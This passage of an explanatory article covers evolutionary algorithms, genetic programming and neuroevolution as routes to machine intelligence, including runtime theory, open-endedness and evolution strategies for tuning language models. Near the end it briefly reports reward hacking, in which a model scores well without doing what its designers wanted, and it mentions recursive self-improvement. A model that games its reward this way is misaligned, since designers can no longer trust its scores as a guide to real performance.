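# Evolutionary algorithms as a route to open-ended machine intelligence, and what their limits mean for AI forecasts

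## What evolutionary search is and how it might produce intelligence

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new candidates by varying the old ones, scores them, and keeps the better ones as parents for the next round. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can store and score, such as a timetable, the shape of an antenna, the weights of a neural network, or the source code of a program. People mostly use the method when they can measure how good a solution is but do not know how to construct one.

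Forecasts of AI discuss evolutionary search partly because natural evolution is the only process that has demonstrably produced general intelligence. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm. They suggest that an artificial process of the same kind could be a path to AI, since the natural one produced human intellects. Some forecasters go further and argue that an estimate of the computation evolution used would set an upper limit on the computation needed to build intelligence, because in the worst case one could repeat the search. That limit holds only if an artificial search would do what the natural one did. Stanley and colleagues saw little sign of this in 2017. They wrote that most evolutionary algorithms run for a couple of days and then converge on a solution or get stuck.

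The idea is about as old as AI research. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would work faster than nature had. In Berlin in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg made random changes to physical shapes in an air flow, kept the changes that helped, and named the method the evolution strategy. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, developed the genetic algorithm, which also recombines pairs of candidates, and set out a theory of it in a 1975 book. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017), the early theories tried to explain how such algorithms behave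 but did not estimate how long they take. Researchers started to count the steps, as they would for any other randomised algorithm, only in the early 1990s.

### The loop and the landscape

In the general form that Lehre and Oliveto give, an evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, each a string of *n* bits. It picks a parent at random and copies it, flipping each bit with a small probability, usually 1/*n*, and repeats this until it has a batch of offspring. It then keeps the fittest of the parents and offspring, discards the rest, and starts the next round. The step that makes a new candidate is called the variation operator. Here it is mutation, which changes one parent; the other common choice is crossover, which combines two. The fitness function scores each candidate. The loop has no test for a perfect answer, so the user has to limit how long it runs. Researchers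 usually measure running time in fitness evaluations, because scoring a candidate tends to take far more computation than making one.

Biologists distinguish an organism's genes from its body, and evolutionary algorithms make the same distinction. The variation operator changes the genotype, and the fitness function scores the phenotype that the genotype describes. For a wing, the genotype might be a list of forty numbers and the phenotype the wing they define, tested in a simulated air flow. In the simplest problems, the two are the same. Where they differ, a small change to the genotype may do nothing to the phenotype, improve it slightly, or wreck it. Computer programs are a bad case because changing one character will stop most of them from running.

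A fitness landscape maps every possible candidate to its score, with neighbours one variation apart. If height represents score, an evolutionary algorithm climbs the landscape. It can stall on a local optimum, a candidate that outscores all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. It can also drift on a plateau, where all the neighbours score the same and selection cannot favour one over another. Researchers can calculate how much these obstacles hinder the search, at least in simple problems.

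### What partial credit is worth

The smallest evolutionary algorithm has one parent and one child per round. In this example, the candidates are strings of 100 bits and the target is the string of 100 ones. Each round, the child is a copy of the parent in which every bit flips with probability 1/100, and it replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Exactly one bit flips in about 37% of rounds, and no bits flip in almost as many.

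Suppose first that the score is the number of ones. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short argument for how long the search takes. If *s* bits are still wrong, the chance that a mutation corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least *s*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the expected wait for the next improvement is at most *en*/*s* rounds. For a string of 100 bits, that is five or six rounds when 50 bits are wrong and about 270 when one is wrong. Adding up the waits gives a total whose leading term is *e*·*n*·ln *n*, or about 1,250 evaluations for 100 bits. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) worked out the smaller terms in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*. The largest of these subtracts about 1.9*n*, and including them all brings the total to about 1,070.

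If only the scoring changes, so that the string of 100 ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0, the problem becomes what the literature calls the needle in a haystack. Every child ties with its parent until the search finds the needle, so the search accepts every child and wanders. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derive the exact expected time, which is about 1.58 × 2<sup>*n*</sup> at this mutation rate. For 100 bits that is 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> evaluations, or about 60 trillion years at a billion evaluations a second. This is slower than trying all 2<sup>100</sup> strings in order, because the search keeps revisiting strings it has already tried.

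The two cases have the same algorithm and target, and differ only in whether a partly right answer raises the score. There are also cases in between. If the score counts only the unbroken run of ones from the left, a correct bit further along adds nothing until every bit before it is correct, and the search takes about 8,600 evaluations. Doerr and Kelley also analyse a version that counts only whole blocks, in order. With ten blocks of ten bits, the search has to find the one correct setting out of 1,024 for each block, and their formula gives about 200,000 evaluations in total.

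A local optimum can be harder than either. If the score counts ones as before but drops for any string with one or two zeros left, the search climbs quickly to 97 ones and then has to correct the last three bits in a single mutation. Lehre and Oliveto's bounds put the wait for that jump between 1 million and 2.7 million evaluations. In general, according to *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020), crossing a valley *k* bits wide takes on the order of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> evaluations, and a search that flips only one bit at a time never crosses it.

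| What earns credit | Expected evaluations for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| Every correct bit | about 1,070 |
| Correct bits in an unbroken run from the left | about 8,600 |
| Complete blocks of ten, in order | about 200,000 |
| Every correct bit, with the last three needed at once | about 1 to 2.7 million |
| Only the complete string | about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

Even the needle is not the worst case. Hwang and colleagues cite deceptive functions, on which the expected time of the one-parent search is on the order of *n*<sup>*n*</sup>, or 10<sup>200</sup> for 100 bits. These are toy problems, and mutation alone is a weak form of evolution: the same paper cites a problem on which an algorithm with crossover takes polynomial time and the one-parent search takes exponential time. Still, the dependence on partial credit carries over to anything one might want to evolve. A fitness function that gave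 zero to every program short of general intelligence would be a needle in a far larger haystack. Anyone who hopes to evolve intelligence has to assume that a graded path leads there, and also that a fitness function, or an environment that serves as one, rewards the steps along it. (There are theoretical limits on evolution besides this one.)

### When a search counts as open-ended

The bit-string search reaches its target, the string of ones, after about a thousand rounds and produces the same string from then on. Natural evolution had no such target and kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. Researchers call such a process open-ended, though they have not fully agreed on what the term means, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) acknowledges.

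*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most usable definition of open-endedness. It requires a system that produces a sequence of artefacts and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artefact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is novel if, for any *t* and *T*, some later artefact *T*′ has a larger expected error. It is learnable if, for any given artefact, the expected error falls as the observer sees more of the earlier ones. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable.

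AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets both conditions, novelty and learnability. The artefacts are the successive versions of the program during training, and the observer is an expert human player. The versions are novel because they win with moves that professionals would rarely make. They are learnable because people who study the program's play improve their results against it, though training continues to produce versions that beat a player who has studied the earlier ones. A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, and after that nothing on the screen is less predictable than anything else. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the output may be novel, but it is no longer learnable, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

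Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in such a program, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, counts as open-ended for about a month of training, after which its novelty starts to level off.

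Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose measuring the minimum information about its environment that an agent needs to earn a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising that quantity at a steady rate, without limit. Picking one of *N* options never requires more than log₂ *N* bits of information, so a task whose answers are 100-bit strings can never require more than 100 bits, whatever the scoring rule. So far they have worked out the definition only for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. The definition by Hughes and colleagues is easier to apply to existing systems, but the objection to it is sound, and whether a process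 that passes their test also keeps improving has to be measured separately.

### Three things evolution might improve

A good deal of confusion about self-improving AI comes from conflating three meanings of "improving". At the first level, evolution improves the solver of a task. The bit string gets better, while the mutation rate, the scoring and the selection rule stay as the programmer set them. Genetic programming, which breeds computer programs for a set task, works at this level. The recent systems in which a language model writes the mutations mostly do too.

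The second level is the mechanisms of variation or learning. *Evolutionary Computing* describes the standard example, which comes from Rechenberg's tradition. The genotype carries both the solution and the size of the mutations its offspring will undergo. A child inherits a slightly altered mutation size, then uses it to alter the solution. The fitness function never scores the mutation size, but a good one spreads because the lineages that carry it produce better solutions. *Epigenetic opportunities for Evolutionary Computation* (2021) treats this as a form of evolvability, a population's capacity to produce useful variants, as distinct from its present fitness. AutoML-Zero, a Google project that tried to evolve learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, also belongs at this level.

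Tuning the mutation rate does not always help much. It can speed up a search when fitness scores guide it toward the solution, but it cannot supply that guidance when the scores lack it. On the problem that rewards an unbroken run of ones, Doerr and Kelley report that the best fixed mutation rate reduces the number of evaluations from about 8,600 to 7,700, and the best possible schedule of changing rates reduces it to about 6,900, a saving of a fifth. On the needle problem, their formula shows that flipping each bit with probability one half, which amounts to a fresh random guess every time, reduces the number from 1.58 × 2<sup>100</sup> to 2<sup>100</sup>.

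At the third level, an agent designs a successor that is better at designing the next one. I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop could run through people, AI agents and automated evaluators instead of one program rewriting itself, provided that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for further gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, is an attempt to reach this level.

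The second and third levels are easy to confuse. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar progression and notes that an agent may modify itself while a fixed procedure still generates and evaluates the modifications. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which follows a classification by Roman Yampolskiy, draws the line where the improvement mechanism itself improves, and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly crossed it. To classify a particular system in practice, one can list the parts of the loop that its designers wrote and the system cannot change.

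## Genetic programming and its human-competitive results

In the 1980s, several researchers used evolutionary search to produce small programs and logical expressions, an approach now called genetic programming. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, turned the idea into a general method, set it out in a 1992 book, and spent the next two decades applying it. He claimed in the book that practically any problem in artificial intelligence can be restated as a search for a program, and that genetic programming can carry out the search. Poli, Langdon and colleagues (2007), in a tutorial that Koza co-wrote, describe the aim as getting computers to solve problems without being told explicitly how.

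Genetic programming produced inventions, two of which earned a patent, but it did not progress to large programs. In 2021, nearly thirty years after Koza's book, researchers were still testing it on exercises from programming courses and coding websites, and it failed on about half of the new exercises.

### Breeding a formula

Koza represented each program as a tree so that it would still run after a random change. In the tree for *x* + 1, the function + sits at the top, with its two inputs, *x* and 1, below it. If every function accepts whatever the others return, any branch can replace any other and the resulting program still runs.

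Before a run, the user chooses a set of functions, a set of inputs and constants, and a fitness function, which usually measures error on a list of test cases with known answers. The computer generates a population of random program trees, runs each one on every test case and adds up the errors. To choose a parent, it typically draws a few trees at random and takes the one with the smallest total error. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a copy of a random branch from another. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. The children form the next generation, and the run continues until a program passes every test or the time runs out.

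Suppose the target is *x*² + *x* + 1 and the test inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so that the right answers are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 7. The user allows addition, subtraction and multiplication. A first generation of four might contain *x* + 1, *x*² + 1, 2*x* and *x* − 2, with total errors of 10, 6, 15 and 25. The first two become parents. Written with each function before its inputs, they and one possible child look like this:

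```
parent 1    (+ x 1)                 total error 10
parent 2    (+ (* x x) 1)           total error 6
child       (+ x (+ (* x x) 1))     total error 0
```

Replacing the constant in parent 1 with the whole of parent 2 gives a child that is the target formula, but this was a lucky cut. Crossover can cut parent 1 at three points and parent 2 at five, so there are 15 possible children. One is the target and one other, *x* + *x*², beats both parents. Eleven score worse than parent 2. A real run therefore needs a large population and many generations, even when the parents already contain all the right pieces.

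### What counted as competitive with humans

By 2010, genetic programming had produced 76 results that matched human work, according to *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010). The exact number is a little uncertain, since Koza's table runs to entry 77 because one entry repeats others, and two different entries are numbered 22.

A result qualified if it met any one of eight criteria. It could match or improve on a patented invention, equal a result that was new to science when a journal published it, equal an entry in an archive kept by experts, or merit publication however it was produced. It could also equal the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, match something its field once considered an achievement, solve a problem of undisputed difficulty, or compete successfully against people or their programs. Some of these criteria are generous. One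 qualifying result is a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at RoboCup 1998. Of the 31 results that involve patents, 29 reproduced or infringed an existing invention. The other two were new, and both concern controllers, which are devices that keep a quantity such as temperature or motor speed at a set value.

One of the rediscoveries is a lowpass filter, a circuit that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. Koza's group bred programs that build a circuit step by step, starting from a trivial one, often a single wire. The best circuit in the random first generation had one working part, a capacitor that diverted some of the signal to ground. The best circuit of the run was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor, and it infringed a patent George Campbell obtained in 1917.

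The group later tried to match the functions of six analog circuits that other inventors had patented in 2000 and 2001. Runs of about 80 hours on 1,000 processors produced circuits that did the same jobs, and only one of the six infringed the original patent. Some of the others used the patent's principle in a different structure, and some bore no resemblance to the original. The search therefore did more than reconstruct known designs, but it started from specifications that a human inventor had already met with a modest number of parts.

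### The human share of the work

Koza argued that these results required little expertise from the user, because most of them used notation engineers already use. For lenses, the programs produced standard optical prescriptions. For the wire antennas of Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden, the main function added a straight piece of wire of a given length at a given angle. Neither representation included rules of thumb about good lenses or antennas.

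Much of the expertise behind genetic programming's human-competitive results was in the fitness function. Engineers had written simulators that could calculate how almost any circuit, lens or antenna would behave, and users had turned each design goal into a score. For most of the results, the simulators used most of the computing time. They also made partial credit possible. A single capacitor filters a signal slightly, so it outscores a circuit that does nothing, and the search can build on it. Koza noted that the first generation almost never contains a good design with many parts, because the parts have to be connected correctly and their values have to suit one another.

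He also argued that the results improved with computing power, and gave figures for the machines his group used between 1987 and 2002:

| Machine | Years | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
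| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The number of results doesn't follow speed closely, since the last machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec and produced the same number. Koza put more weight on the kind of result, which progressed from toy problems to old patents, then to recent patents, and then to the two new controllers, which took a single run of almost 29 days. His group was also improving its methods during those years, for instance by extending circuit design to the physical layout of the parts, so the table doesn't show how much of the progress came from faster hardware and how much from better methods. Koza nevertheless expected the trend to continue and predicted a growing flow of more intricate designs. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes after a decade and less than a minute after two.

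### Why larger programs did not follow

Campbell's ladder has 14 working parts. Useful software has thousands or millions, and several obstacles stood between the two.

The most visible obstacle is bloat, in which programs keep growing without getting better. Evolved trees fill up with code that has no effect, such as a long expression multiplied by *x* − *x*. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) repeats the common observation that exceptionally long programs rarely contribute much to a solution. They survive partly because inert code protects them. When crossover cuts into a branch that does nothing, the child scores as well as its parent, whereas the same cut in a compact program would probably ruin the child. William Langdon, who co-wrote the 2007 tutorial, studied this process in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017). Among the parents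 that passed the top of their tree to a failed child, about 90% were smaller than average. Larger programs had fewer failed children, so the programs in the population grew.

Crossover also breaks working parts. Holland's theory of genetic algorithms held that recombination would bring together good building blocks from different parents, and Koza's method relies on the same idea. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes experiments from 1998 in which Poli and Langdon recorded every recurring code pattern in a population. They found that crossover frequently disrupted these patterns early in a run. A gentler version was just as disruptive at first but much less so later.

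Some researchers have since stopped using crossover to write programs. Helmuth (2018) tested a mutation operator that adds and deletes instructions at separate points in a program, and found that it matched or outperformed every alternative in the comparison. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) configured PushGP, a widely used genetic programming system, with the settings that had performed best in earlier work, which include this kind of mutation and no crossover.

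Langdon identified a further obstacle, which a better variation operator would not remove. Many functions pass on less information than they receive. If the left input of an OR gate is 1, the gate returns 1 whatever the right input is, so changing the right input doesn't affect the output. As a rough illustration, suppose that each gate blocks a change half the time. A change 10 levels below the output then reaches it on about one test case in 1,000, and a change 30 levels below on about one in a billion. The rate depends on the functions used; exact addition, for example, passes on every change. But Langdon found that in large trees, the output of a whole branch may not depend on any of its inputs.

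The deep part of a large program is then a fitness plateau. Selection acts on the output, so it can't reward improvements or remove faults that don't affect the output. Making the program larger adds more such code. More test cases help only slightly, because the chance that a change affects the output falls exponentially with depth.

Human programmers keep large programs manageable by writing a piece of code once and calling it from many places, but a plain tree cannot do this. For example, a program might have to decide whether a string of eight bits contains an odd number of ones. If the only functions are AND, OR and NOT, the smallest tree contains 64 references to its inputs. With a subroutine that compares two bits, seven calls are enough. Koza's group let its programs evolve subroutines and used them to repeat parts of circuits. But any change to a subroutine affects every place that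 calls it, so a change that helps in one place can cause harm in several others. A standard run also begins with random programs, so nothing evolved for one problem is available for the next.

### Tests on programming exercises

For many years, the field had no agreed way to measure progress on general programming. *TinyverseGP* (2025) notes long-standing criticism that the field's benchmarks lacked rigour. In *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, Helmuth and Spector (2015) collected 29 problems from introductory courses, such as counting the odd numbers in a list or translating words into pig Latin. These were small tasks, but Helmuth (2015) hoped that genetic programming would eventually write large pieces of software.

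The suite specifies each problem with examples of inputs and correct outputs, usually 100 to 200. A program counts as a solution only if it passes all of these and a further set not used in the search. Here too, people supply some of the structure by choosing the data types the problem is likely to need, and the system receives all the instructions for those types. When the output is text, the fitness function counts the edits needed to turn it into the correct answer, so a nearly correct output gets partial credit.

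PushGP initially solved 22 of the 29 problems at least once, and on average succeeded in 23 runs out of 100. Helmuth and Kelly (2021) report in *PSB2* that by 2021 the best results had risen to 25 problems and 42 runs. They considered the suite outdated and published a harder one, with 25 problems from coding websites and college courses. PushGP solved 13 of these and succeeded in an average of 10 runs out of 100. These figures are low partly because Helmuth and Kelly left out any problem on which PushGP succeeded more than 60% of the time.

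Part of the later progress came from a better selection method called lexicase selection, which compares candidates on one test case at a time, in random order, instead of adding up their errors. A program that handles a rare case well can become a parent even if its total score is poor. Hernandez and colleagues report that a version using a random sample of the test cases in each generation raised the number of problems solved in the 2021 suite to 17.

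### Copilot and the field's replies

In the same year, GitHub released Copilot, a tool in which a language model trained on public code suggests whole functions. Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, gave it the English descriptions of the problems in both suites and allowed up to ten suggestions for each. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 older problems, while the two leading kinds of genetic programming each solved 25. On the newer suite, Copilot solved 15 of the 25 problems and genetic programming solved 17.

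The similar scores come from different tests. The genetic programming figures pool many papers, and a problem counted as solved if a single run in any of them succeeded. Six newer problems were solved only by genetic programming, which succeeded in fewer than 10% of runs on each. A run could take days, while Copilot answered in seconds. Sobania and colleagues pointed out that a programmer could write a small function faster than the hundred or more examples that a run needs, and that the evolved code was often bloated and hard to read. They concluded that genetic programming was not ready for practical software development.

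Copilot had probably been trained on some of the problems. When Sobania and colleagues typed only the first words of one description, it completed both the description and a related function. But when they altered a different problem, Copilot implemented every change correctly, so memorization alone does not explain its results.

Hernandez and colleagues, who work in the field, replied that the comparison gave the two methods different information. An English description often includes the procedure, whereas genetic programming has to infer it from examples. They ran PushGP against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and varied the information the model received. Each method had 100 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

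| System | Problems solved in the 2021 suite, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| PushGP, first results (2021) | 13 |
| Copilot, descriptions (2021) | 15 |
| Copilot, descriptions (2024) | 20 |
| GPT-4o, descriptions only | 13 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 |
| GPT-4o, descriptions and examples | 18 |
| PushGP in the same comparison, examples only | 17 |
| PushGP and GPT-4o combined | 23 |

With examples alone, PushGP solved slightly more problems than GPT-4o, including five that the model never solved in any form. Its success rates were less favourable. It solved four of its 17 problems in only one run out of 100 each. On the problem of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it succeeded in 14 runs out of 100, while GPT-4o, given both the description and the examples, succeeded every time. The attempts also weren't equivalent, because one PushGP run can test up to 1.2 million programs,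 while GPT-4o had to write one program without running it. Hernandez and colleagues counter that the model's training used far more computation than any PushGP run, and they suggest giving genetic programming a comparable amount, which nobody has done. The result supports their narrower claim that the two methods solved different problems in 2025, but it can't show how PushGP would fare against newer models or against a model that can test and revise its code.

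Some genetic programming researchers now seem to be looking for a narrower role for the method. In *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award*, Helmuth and Spector (2026) look back on their first suite and consider where genetic programming might still do better than language models. *BACE* (2026), which uses language models to evolve programs and their tests together, places genetic programming in the period before such models.

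Genetic programming remains in use for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, as in the *x*² + *x* + 1 example. Unlike a nearly correct sorting program, a formula that nearly fits can be useful, and every improvement in fit raises the score. The formulas can also be short enough for a person to read. *TinyverseGP* cites comparisons in which symbolic regression was competitive in accuracy with models that people cannot interpret. Recent work often adds a language model to the process. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026) tests parent-selection rules written by a language model, and *EvoSpeak* (2025) combines language models with decision rules that genetic programming evolved. Other researchers have used a language model for the variation step itself.

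## Neuroevolution, from small networks to billions of parameters

Neuroevolution is evolutionary search over neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by weighted connections. Networks suit this method better than program trees do because a slight change to one weight usually changes a network's behaviour only slightly. A nearly correct network therefore tends to score nearly as well as a correct one, so the search can reward partial progress. But the number of weights can make the search difficult. A controller for a simple machine may need a dozen, while a large language model has billions.

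Since 2025, researchers have used evolution to tune language models with as many as 14 billion parameters, but gradient descent had already trained those models. The largest network that anyone has clearly evolved from random weights seems to have about 5 million parameters.

### Growing a network with NEAT

In early neuroevolution, the experimenter usually chose a network's structure and evolved only its weights. Evolving the structure too saves the experimenter from guessing how many units a task needs, but it makes crossover harder. Crossover can lose a unit even when both parents have the same hidden units in a different order. For example, crossing [A, B, C] with [C, B, A] can produce [C, B, C], which has no A. Parents with different structures are even harder to match up.

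In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) solved this problem by recording ancestry. Their method, NEAT, gives each connection a serial number when a mutation first creates it, and all descendants inherit that number. Crossover lines up the parents' connections by number. If both parents have a connection, the child takes either version at random. If only one has it, the child takes it only if that parent is fitter. This lets the program combine networks of different sizes into a working child without analysing what their parts do.

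Adding a connection or unit to a network usually lowers its score at first, because evolution has not yet tuned the new weights. In an ordinary population, the altered network would die out before it could improve. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, based on how many connections they don't share and how much the weights of their shared connections differ. A network with a new structure then competes mostly with others like it while its weights improve. NEAT also divides each network's score by the size of its species, which stops any one species from taking over.

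NEAT also starts with small networks, in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs with no hidden units. Mutations add structure piece by piece, so the search begins with few weights and keeps more only when larger networks score better.

The main test was balancing two poles of different lengths on a moving cart. When the network received the velocities of the cart and poles, NEAT needed an average of 3,600 evaluations, about the same as the best fixed-structure method, which needed 3,800. Without the velocities, a network has to work them out from earlier positions. NEAT then needed about 33,000 evaluations, the fixed-structure method needed 169,000, and an older method that also evolved structure needed 840,000.

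Stanley and Miikkulainen then disabled parts of NEAT on the easier version of the task. With crossover turned off, it needed 5,557 evaluations. With a fixed layer of ten hidden units and no growth, it failed in 80% of runs. Starting from random structures raised the average to about 23,000 evaluations, with 5% of runs failing. Removing species as well raised the average only slightly, to 25,600, but increased the failure rate to 25%. On this task, it seems that starting small made the search faster and species made it more reliable.

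NEAT stores a gene for every connection, so the search space grows with the network. Stanley (2004), in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification*, noted that evolution may fail to find a large network that solves a task even if one exists. HyperNEAT, a later extension, shortens the description by using an indirect encoding, which gives rules for building a network instead of listing every connection. It gives each unit of a large network a position in space and uses NEAT to evolve a second, much smaller network that takes the coordinates of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running the small network on every pair of units sets the weights of the large one, which can have millions of connections. Because each weight depends on position, one mutation can create a symmetry or a repeated pattern across the whole network. Networks without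 such regularities are hard to describe this way.

### Evolution strategies and the cost of dimension

Rechenberg's original evolution strategy compared a parent with a child and kept the better one. Modern versions combine information from all the children, including the poor ones. They keep a single set of weights, θ, and make *n* noisy copies of it. Copy number *i* has the weights θ + σε<sub>*i*</sub>, where ε<sub>*i*</sub> is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. If copy *i* scores *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, the update is

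θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + α × (1/*n*σ) × Σ *R*<sub>*i*</sub>ε<sub>*i*</sub>

where α is the step size. In practice, the program usually subtracts the average score first. If a particular weight was high in the copies that did well and low in those that did badly, the sum raises it. With enough copies, the update points along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest.

The number of copies needed, *n*, grows with the number of parameters, *d*. The simplest case is a linear objective, where the score rises steadily in one direction, the gradient, and stays level in all the others. Each random vector has one component along the gradient and *d* − 1 components at right angles to it. The update weights the vectors by their scores and averages them. The components along the gradient average to a fixed length, which we can call 1. The components at right angles mostly cancel, leaving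 about 1/√*n* in each direction. Since there are *d* − 1 of these directions, their combined length is about √(*d*/*n*).

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) derive this signal and noise for the linear case in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. Together, the signal and noise imply that the cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + *d*/*n*). A cosine of 1 means the update points in the same direction as the gradient, and 0 means it carries no information about the gradient.

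| Parameters | Samples per update | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 1 million | 0.012 |
| 7 billion | 30 | 0.00007 |

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, does not have this problem. It works backwards through the network from the error and calculates the effect of every weight in one pass, which takes about as much computation as three evaluations. An evolution strategy needs a million evaluations to estimate the gradient of a million-parameter network with a cosine of 0.71 to the true gradient.

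Evolution strategies have other advantages. They need only a score, so they work on networks and tasks that have no gradient to calculate. They use less memory because they don't have to store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. They are also easy to spread over many machines, because each machine can regenerate the others' random numbers from a shared seed and they have to exchange only the scores.

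Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used that last advantage in 2017. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took them ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. On Atari games, an hour of training on 720 cores gave results comparable to those of A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, though the evolution strategy needed several times as much game play. The networks had at most a few million parameters.

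In the same year, Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber showed that a plain genetic algorithm could also train networks of this size. The algorithm copied the best networks and added random noise to the copies, without crossover or averaging. They used it to evolve networks with just over 4 million parameters to play Atari games. This took about four hours on a desktop computer or one hour on 720 cores.

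### The revival in language models

Language models were a thousand times larger, and few researchers expected evolution to work on all their weights at once. Earlier attempts had mostly evolved a small part of a model, in one case 325 parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied an evolution strategy to every weight of seven models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per update.

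The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Both methods vary a model's answers rather than its weights, then use backpropagation to make the better answers more likely.

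| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models with the same settings throughout, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model. They also report that the evolution strategy was less prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Later comparisons were closer. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) describes the method only as competitive with GRPO.

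*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes large populations practical. Graphics processors are fast when many inputs share the same weights, but in an ordinary evolution strategy every copy of the model has its own weights. EGGROLL builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two random vectors. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, that takes 16,384 random numbers per copy instead of 67 million. The processor can then do the main multiplication with the shared weights and add a quick correction for each copy. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster, and it ran at up to 91% of the speed of just running the model.

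Noise of this kind covers only a tiny part of the possible changes to a matrix, but the average over many copies does not have this restriction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096 when the score is locally close to linear.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to tune RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. Much of the difference probably comes from memory use, since one processor could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL and only 64 with GRPO. On Qwen models, which have a different architecture, the two methods performed about equally. The largest model they tuned has 14 billion parameters. After 12 hours on 32 processors, its score rose from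 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only from 11% to 13% on HMMT, a harder one.

### How thirty copies can tune seven billion parameters

According to the formula for the linear case, an update from 30 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model moves the weights about 15,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it. This perpendicular movement does no harm if the objective is linear, but real objectives are curved, so moving far enough in a random direction makes the model worse.

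Dailey and colleagues tuned a Qwen model of about this size on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, all 30 copies in each round scored worse than the parent, but the parent kept improving.

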